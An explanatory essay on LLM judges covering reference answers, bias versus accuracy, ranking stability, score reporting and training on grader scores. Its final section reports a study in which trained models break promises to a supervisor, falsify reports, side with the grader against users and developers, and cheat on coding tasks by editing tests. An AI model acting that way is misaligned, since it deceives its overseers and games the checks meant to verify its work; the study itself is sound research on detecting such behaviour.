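### Giving the judge the answer

LLM judges tend to be lenient when they have nothing to compare an answer with. Girrbach and colleagues found that the judges' scores bunch near the top of the scale, because most responses look strong in isolation. In *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, Kranti and Vajjala (2026) tested judges in three languages and found that they often gave credit for wrong answers. Adding a reference answer to the prompt reversed up to 85% of the verdicts in some settings, and the new verdicts generally agreed with human verdicts on a sample.

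Giving a judge the reference answer can make it much more accurate, even if it is a strong model. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) used solar-cell questions whose answers a computer can calculate. Claude Opus 5.5 agreed with the calculated verdict 99.4% of the time when it had the reference answer and 84.9% of the time when it didn't. For Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model, the figures were 88.4% and 55.2%.

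Without the reference, Claude accepted 11% of the wrong answers and rejected 31% of the right ones. Wrong answers were about four times as common, so the two kinds of mistake nearly cancelled out in the overall score. Claude marked 23.0% of the answers right, compared with 20.1% when it had the reference. An evaluator who checked only the overall score for bias would have found about 3 points, although 15% of the verdicts were wrong.

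Grading against references has its own bias, toward strictness. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judging 624 answers against references produced 5 verdicts that were too lenient and 66 that were too strict, mostly because the references were incomplete. An answer that matches the reference is therefore very likely right, but one that doesn't may also be right. Looking up relevant facts and giving them to the judges helped in some of these cases.

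*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) concludes that a reference answer helps when it is the only acceptable answer and does harm when it is one of many, a distinction that matters most for open-ended work. In a test of the first case, with 500 pairs, judges scored 0.919 with the reference answer, 0.852 with relevant background knowledge, and 0.645 with neither, where 0.5 is chance. Part of the reference's advantage arises because a correct answer repeats it and is easy to recognize. In a test of the second case, with 310 summaries, the judge faulted more correct sentences when given a reference summary, but the increase was small enough that it may be due to chance.

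If a reference reply to the grieving friend offered help with meals, a judge might mark down a reply that asked about the friend's mother, even though both are good. Worked examples of several good and bad replies would teach the standard without suggesting that only one reply meets it. Lee and colleagues found that a judge may also ignore a reference that conflicts with what it learned in training, even with common prompt changes meant to prevent this.

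### Why warnings seem to help LLM judges more

For both people and LLM judges, less biased verdicts were not reliably more accurate, and specific information about what a good answer contains usually helped more than general advice. The results for the two groups differ mainly on warnings, perhaps partly because of what the graders already knew. Claude could often tell that a citation was fake, so a warning only had to get it to use that knowledge. A student who doesn't know what experts consider good conflict resolution can't learn it from a warning to avoid the halo effect.

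The two sets of tests also involve different biases. A manager's general ability is evidence of how well she does each part of her job, so raters who try to ignore their overall impression lose some information. A judge loses no information by ignoring an invented citation, because it isn't evidence of anything.

Length is more like halo, since longer answers are sometimes better. In Yin and colleagues' tests, warnings about length didn't raise average accuracy, even on mathematics questions where the judge only had to find the right number. Nobody in these studies warned LLM judges about length on a natural mixture of essays or advice and then compared their verdicts with a careful expert panel's, as Borman and Pulakos did with people.

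## Should less bias or correctness come first?

The students who rated most accurately in Pulakos's study kept most of their halo, so an employer who wants accurate appraisals would train raters differently from one who wants appraisals free of halo. When the two aims conflict, whoever designs the grading has to decide which to put first.

### The case for reducing bias

Even without an answer key, anyone can test for bias by changing the name on an essay and checking whether the score changes. Telling an evaluator to reduce bias therefore suggests a specific step to take, which telling it to "get it right" does not.

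Bias is also predictable. Kahneman and colleagues point out that if a team's shots all land in the same spot off the bull's-eye, we can bet on where the next one will land. An evaluator who learns that a judge adds a point to every essay can subtract it, but can't remove the noise from a single verdict, because nobody knows whether it raised or lowered the score.

Averaging over more questions doesn't remove a judge's bias. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five language models answer the 80 questions in MT-Bench and score one another's answers from 1 to 10. Qwen 2.5 7B gave its own answers an average of 8.02, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same answers 5.99, with a margin of error of 0.23. Using a hundred times as many questions would cut that margin to about 0.02 but leave the two-point gap unchanged.

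Authors have a stake in this too. Kahneman told Nesterak that if an employer turns down a woman because she is a woman, we can recognize the bias in that single decision. She has a complaint even if the employer's decisions are highly accurate overall.

These arguments are sound, but they prove less than they seem to. Bias tests find only the biases someone thought to test for, and a judge can pass them all and still misunderstand the essays. Averaging verdicts helps only people who use the average. A patient who acts on a single wrong verdict is harmed just as much whether noise or bias caused the error.

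Equal treatment also rules out noise. Nesterak describes judges who sentence people to a month, a year or seven years for the same crime. This is unfair even if none of the judges is prejudiced, because the sentence depends on which judge the defendant gets. A grader that was always right would give two equally good essays the same score, so fairness and correctness conflict only because graders make mistakes.

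### The case for correctness

A ranking of judges based only on how little bias they show would put a coin flip at the top. A coin flip doesn't favor the first answer, the longer one or the one with the famous author, but it picks the better answer only half the time. Suppose an LLM judge picks the better answer 80% of the time but leans toward the longer one in close calls. Replacing it with a coin flip would remove the bias but produce 30 fewer correct verdicts per hundred.

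People who want less bias can reply that they mean less bias in a competent judge. That is reasonable, but it implies that bias matters mainly because it gets in the way of correct verdicts. Eliezer Yudkowsky takes this view in his 2006 essay *… What's a Bias, Again?*, on Read the Sequences. He argues that we don't start out with a moral duty to reduce bias, but want the truth, and that biases are only some of the obstacles to it, along with the difficulty of getting information and a lack of computing power. There are so many ways to be wrong that avoiding one of them is little evidence that the answer is right.

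Yudkowsky also uses "bias" only for errors that come from how our minds are built. He calls an error that comes from an adopted false belief a "mistake", which he thinks is much easier to correct. By that definition, a judge that fails a correct history answer because it learned the wrong date is mistaken rather than biased, and removing all its biases would not correct the verdict.

But his essay is about improving one's own reasoning, where mistakes mostly hurt the person who makes them. A grader's errors hurt other people, who may be entitled to equal treatment whether or not it helps anyone find the truth. Putting correctness first is also risky when nobody can measure it, because a grader who feels sure of being right can use that confidence to excuse almost any assumption.

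### Rules that predict better by leaving things out

The other argument for correctness is that graders often judge better when they rely on what they already know. *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) reviews evidence that simple rules, which build in strong assumptions, can beat methods that use all the available information.

One such rule, take-the-best, can predict which of two cities has more people. It starts with the most reliable clue, such as whether a city has a soccer team in the top league. If only one city has a team, the rule picks that city and ignores the other clues. If the clue doesn't separate them, it moves on to the next. Across 20 studies, on subjects such as city populations and school dropout rates, take-the-best used 2.4 clues on average. Multiple regression, a standard statistical method that gives each clue its own weight, used 7.7. Regression fitted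 the known cases better, but take-the-best was more accurate on new ones. Tallying, which counts the clues on each side and weights them equally, was also more accurate than regression on new cases.

Gigerenzer and Brighton explain such results with a version of the error equation:

$$\text{total error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \text{noise}$$

They use "variance" to mean how much a rule's predictions change depending on which examples it learned from, which is close to what Kahneman calls noise. They use "noise" to mean the unpredictable part of the outcome, which no rule can remove.

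One demonstration used 30 noisy temperature readings from an invented place where the true temperature follows a cubic curve over the year. A simpler, quadratic curve can't match the true pattern, so it is biased. A tenth-degree polynomial, which has eleven adjustable numbers, can match it, but it also fits the random errors in the readings. The quadratic curve predicted new temperatures more accurately.

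The subtitle of Gigerenzer and Brighton's paper, "Why Biased Minds Make Better Inferences", suits the temperature curve better than take-the-best. When they compared that rule with a more elaborate version of itself, bias explained almost none of the difference, and whichever version had less variance did better. In one of the two artificial worlds they tested, take-the-best did worse even though it was unbiased. They describe every such rule as a bet on what the world is like, so a rule can fail when the world is different.

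The researchers could also look up the populations and the dropout rates. A grader who guesses that longer essays are better can't check that guess without trusted labels. The evidence supports using prior knowledge with a track record much more strongly than using a hunch about what good essays look like.

### Pulling scores toward the average

A small calculation shows how a biased grader can be more accurate, and whom the bias harms. Let q be how far an output's quality lies above or below the average, with a variance of 1. The grader's impression is x = q + e, where e is noise that also has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to quality. If the grader reports x, the error is e, so the mean squared error is 1.

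Now suppose the grader knows what the average output is like and pulls each score halfway toward it, reporting x/2. The error is x/2 − q = (e − q)/2, and the mean squared error is

$$\frac{1 + 1}{4} = 0.5$$

The error has halved. But an output two units above average now scores only 1 on average, so it is underrated by 1. Its expected squared error is now 1.25 (1² from the bias plus 0.25 from the remaining noise), which is worse than before.

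| Quality above average | Average score after halving | Squared error, original | Squared error, halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 2.50 |

The rule helps every output within about 1.73 units of the average. If quality follows a bell curve, that is about 92% of them. The other 8% are the best and the worst, and funders and prize committees are often looking for the best.

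Which score counts as biased depends on whether we group essays by the score they deserve or by the grader's first impression. Suppose the average essay deserves 6. Essays that deserve 8 get 7 on average under the halving rule, so their writers can fairly call it biased. But if quality and noise both follow bell curves, essays that the grader's first impression puts at 8 deserve only 7 on average, because noise raised many of their scores. The halving rule gives these essays 7, so the halved score is the better guide for the person who uses the mark, while the original score is fairer to the person who wrote an excellent essay.

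### What equal treatment costs

A grader who pulls everyone's score toward the same average at least gives the same score to work that makes the same impression. Using different averages for different groups conflicts more with fairness, because such work can then get different scores depending on the group.

Suppose research proposals from well-known laboratories deserve 7 on average and those from other laboratories deserve 5. The two groups are the same size, and within each, the quality of the proposals and the noise in a reviewer's impressions both have a variance of 1. A reviewer who sees the laboratory's name can pull each impression halfway toward that group's average, for a mean squared error of 0.5. A reviewer who doesn't see the name can at best pull each impression a third of the way toward the overall average of 6, for a mean squared error of 0.67.

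Using the laboratory's name makes the scores more accurate, but it also gives equally good proposals different scores. A proposal that strikes the reviewer as an 8 ends up with 7.5 if it comes from a well-known laboratory and 6.5 if it doesn't. An excellent proposal from an obscure laboratory loses points because other proposals from such laboratories are weaker on average.

Averaging independent reviews reduces the conflict without settling it. If four reviewers read each proposal independently, the variance of the noise in their average falls to 0.25. The best mean squared error is then 0.20 with the names and 0.22 without them, so hiding the names raises the error by only 0.02. This works only if the reviewers' errors are independent and the proposal contains what they need to know. More readings of a proposal won't show whether a laboratory can keep its equipment running.

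How far an evaluator should go to remove bias also depends on what happens to the verdicts afterward.

### Ranking systems

Adding a point to every system's score or halving every score's distance from the average leaves the systems in the same order, so neither change makes a ranking more or less accurate.

The best-known evidence that rankings can stay stable when assessors disagree comes from information retrieval, the study of search engines. Researchers compare search engines on a fixed set of documents and questions, and human assessors decide which documents are relevant to each question. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (Voorhees, 2000) examined what happens when the assessors change. Three assessors independently judged documents for each of 48 topics. They often disagreed, with a typical overlap of about 0.4, where 1 would be complete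 agreement.

The rankings of the search engines hardly changed from one set of judgments to another. The average Kendall's tau between the rankings was 0.938, according to NIST, the US standards institute where Voorhees did the work. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so 0.938 means they agreed on about 97% of pairs. NIST's *Compute Correlation among Rankings* reports a similar average, 0.96, when assessors judged whether short answers to factual questions were correct.

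Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, repeated the study on a newer collection with shorter documents and four grades of relevance. Eight researchers in the field judged the documents again, for queries including "dog day afternoon meaning", which could refer to the phrase or the film. Their agreement with the original assessors was poor (Cohen's kappa of 0.11 to 0.19 on the four grades), but the system rankings stayed similar (Kendall's tau of about 0.88 to 0.90). Some systems built on language models moved much more than the rest and often lost places. The team had suspected that newer systems might have adapted to the original assessors' opinions, but the results don't prove it.

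Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five LLM judges compare pairs of answers that people had already voted on. The answers came from 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons among nine chatbots. The table shows how many of the 36 pairs of chatbots each judge ranked in a different order than the voters did.

| Judge | Kendall's tau with voters | Pairs in a different order |
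|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.67 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.17 | 15 |

These figures measure closeness to the voters, so they don't show that Haiku judges answers better than the larger Opus. With only nine chatbots, random mistakes could have produced the same correlations. But Han and Kim also found that some models differed systematically from the voters. Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite favored chatbots from their own companies, and Luna strongly favored Anthropic's.

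That pattern probably explains much of the contrast with the search engines. An assessor who mistakenly thinks a query is about a film changes every search engine's scores, and will misread the next query differently or not at all. A judge that favors one company's style gives that company's chatbot an advantage on question after question. Even a bias that every judge shares cancels out of a ranking only if it affects every system equally.

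Collecting more verdicts doesn't always bring a judge to the voters' conclusion. On 22 of the 23 pairs where the voters had a clear preference, Haiku and Flash-Lite reliably reached that conclusion after 25 verdicts, while human votes needed at least 50 on 8 of the pairs. These two judges were therefore less noisy than individual voters. But Opus failed to reach the voters' conclusion reliably on 8 pairs, and Luna on 16, at any sample size the researchers could test.

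Checking one judge against another company's judge helped only by screening out Luna's mistakes. Conclusions that two judges shared matched the voters 90% of the time on average, compared with 80% for single judges. Haiku and Flash-Lite gained nothing from checking each other because they were wrong about the same pair. Requiring either of them to agree with Luna left a conclusion on only 8 of the 23 pairs.

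Human assessors can change a ranking too. In *NormasTCU* (2026), a test of 15 search systems on Brazilian legal texts, relying on one assessor's judgments moved the third-placed system to ninth. Rankings are least stable when systems perform similarly. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Kendall's tau between LLM-based and human rankings fell to around 0.51 when only the 20 best systems were compared.

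### Reporting a score

A company that publishes an average score can't rely on the judge's bias canceling out. On MT-Bench, Zhu and colleagues' five judges gave Qwen 2.5 7B average scores ranging from 5.99 to 8.39. A company could advertise any of these averages with a narrow margin of error.

Zhu and colleagues suggest assigning the judges in rotation, so that each scores an equal share of the answers. If one judge usually scores half a point above the panel's average, the other judges' lower scores offset it, and the total cost is the same as using one judge. With five judge calls per question, the variance of the scores was about 27% to 40% lower than with a randomly chosen judge for each answer. But the panel's average still contains any bias that all five judges share.

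Search researchers have a similar rule. Voorhees warns in *Philosophy of IR Evaluation* that absolute scores change when the assessor changes, and says that a small, fair set of judgments is always preferable to a larger one that may be biased. "Always" slightly overstates the case, because a much larger set with a small bias can give a more accurate estimate. Suppose a clinic estimates what share of a chatbot's replies is acceptable, and the true figure is about half. A hundred unbiased verdicts give a typical error of 0.05, while ten thousand verdicts with a bias of 0.02 give about 0.021. But to choose the larger set, the clinic has to know that the bias is that small, and it can learn this only from verdicts it trusts.

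The halving rule is a bad choice here. Suppose a chatbot's replies are two units better than average. With 1,000 replies, the average of the original scores has a mean squared error of only 0.001, because the noise nearly cancels out. The average of the halved scores is off by one unit, however many replies the grader reads. Halving makes most single verdicts more accurate, but it makes the mean squared error of this average a thousand times larger.

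### Deciding single cases

When a verdict decides whether one applicant gets a grant, there are no other verdicts to average it with. Bias and noise count equally in the error equation, and Kahneman told Nesterak that he suspects noise is the larger problem in many situations. He and his co-authors call accuracy the goal in a passage from their book that appears in Character Lab's *Noise*. The case for putting correctness first is strongest for verdicts like this, as long as the grader doesn't achieve it by penalizing people for the group they belong to.

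For such cases, Kahneman advises graders to break the judgment into parts, assess each part separately on the facts, and form an overall view only at the end. This advice doesn't target any particular bias. If the judgment is simple enough, a checklist can replace it. He does welcome variety in some fields, though, such as film reviewing.

People may not welcome such discipline. According to Nesterak, US sentencing guidelines took effect in 1984 and became advisory in 2005 after judges objected to losing their discretion. Kahneman says that noise then returned to roughly its previous level and that the judges were happier. Some defendants were presumably not happier, because their sentences again depended more on which judge heard the case.

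Squared error also treats mistakes in both directions alike, even when one is worse than the other. Suppose approving a dangerous medical reply does 20 times as much harm as rejecting a safe one. The clinic should then reject any reply with more than a 1 in 21 chance of being dangerous. It will reject many safe replies, and its pass rate will be far below the share of replies that are safe, so its verdicts will be statistically biased. They are still the right decisions, but the clinic shouldn't use them to report how many of the chatbot's replies are safe.

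### Training a model on the scores

Developers also use graders' scores to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers, and training makes the kinds that score well more likely. Random errors mostly slow training down, because they don't reward any particular kind of answer the way a steady bias does.

Suppose a grader's scores have random noise with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the grader also adds 0.1 points to any answer that ends with a summary. In a single verdict, this bonus accounts for about 1% of the mean squared error, too little to notice. Averaged over 10,000 answers, the noise shrinks to 0.01 points, while the bonus is still 0.1. Training can pick up the bonus, and the model may learn to end every answer with a summary.

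A model might also learn, more generally, to work out what the grader rewards and produce it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apollo Research and OpenAI, calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because, when the grader rewards the behavior developers intend, a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that is trying to do what they intend.

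To tell them apart, the researchers changed what models believed about the grader. They took saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from several points in one reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They trained one version of a copy on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained another version on documents with these preferences reversed. The documents had to contrast the two parties because, in early trials, models that read about only one party's preferences inferred that the others shared them.

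Each version then faced a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could finish the work only by using it. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

| Copy of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The early copy's behavior changed by 16 percentage points depending on what it believed about the grader, and the late copy's changed by 78. In one example, the late copy recalled that the leadership treated a broken promise as a failure, but it reasoned that the grader would want the tests to pass and broke its promise. A second task, which tempted the model to falsify a report, showed a similar pattern.

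The researchers also used harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding tests, later copies increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. The results changed comparatively little when the conflict didn't involve the grader. The trend was clear on some tests and weak or uncertain on others.

A further check used versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 that Redwood Research had trained in a way that led them to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. On one style choice, the ordinary gpt-oss-120b shifted 33 percentage points toward the grader's preference, while the version that cheated shifted 86. For Kimi K2.5, the shift was 2 points for the ordinary model and 15 for the version that cheated.

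The evidence on how reward-seeking develops comes from one training run of one model family, and the invented documents may have changed the models in other ways. The tasks were mostly short coding problems, so the study doesn't show how quickly a model would learn an LLM judge's bias toward long essays. But a model that behaved like the late copy could follow a grader's bias even when it had learned that its developers wanted something else.

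This makes steady bias the most worrying error in training. It also limits what correct verdicts can achieve. Even a grader that never made a mistake would give the same scores to a model that shared its developers' aims and to one that optimized only for the grader's approval.
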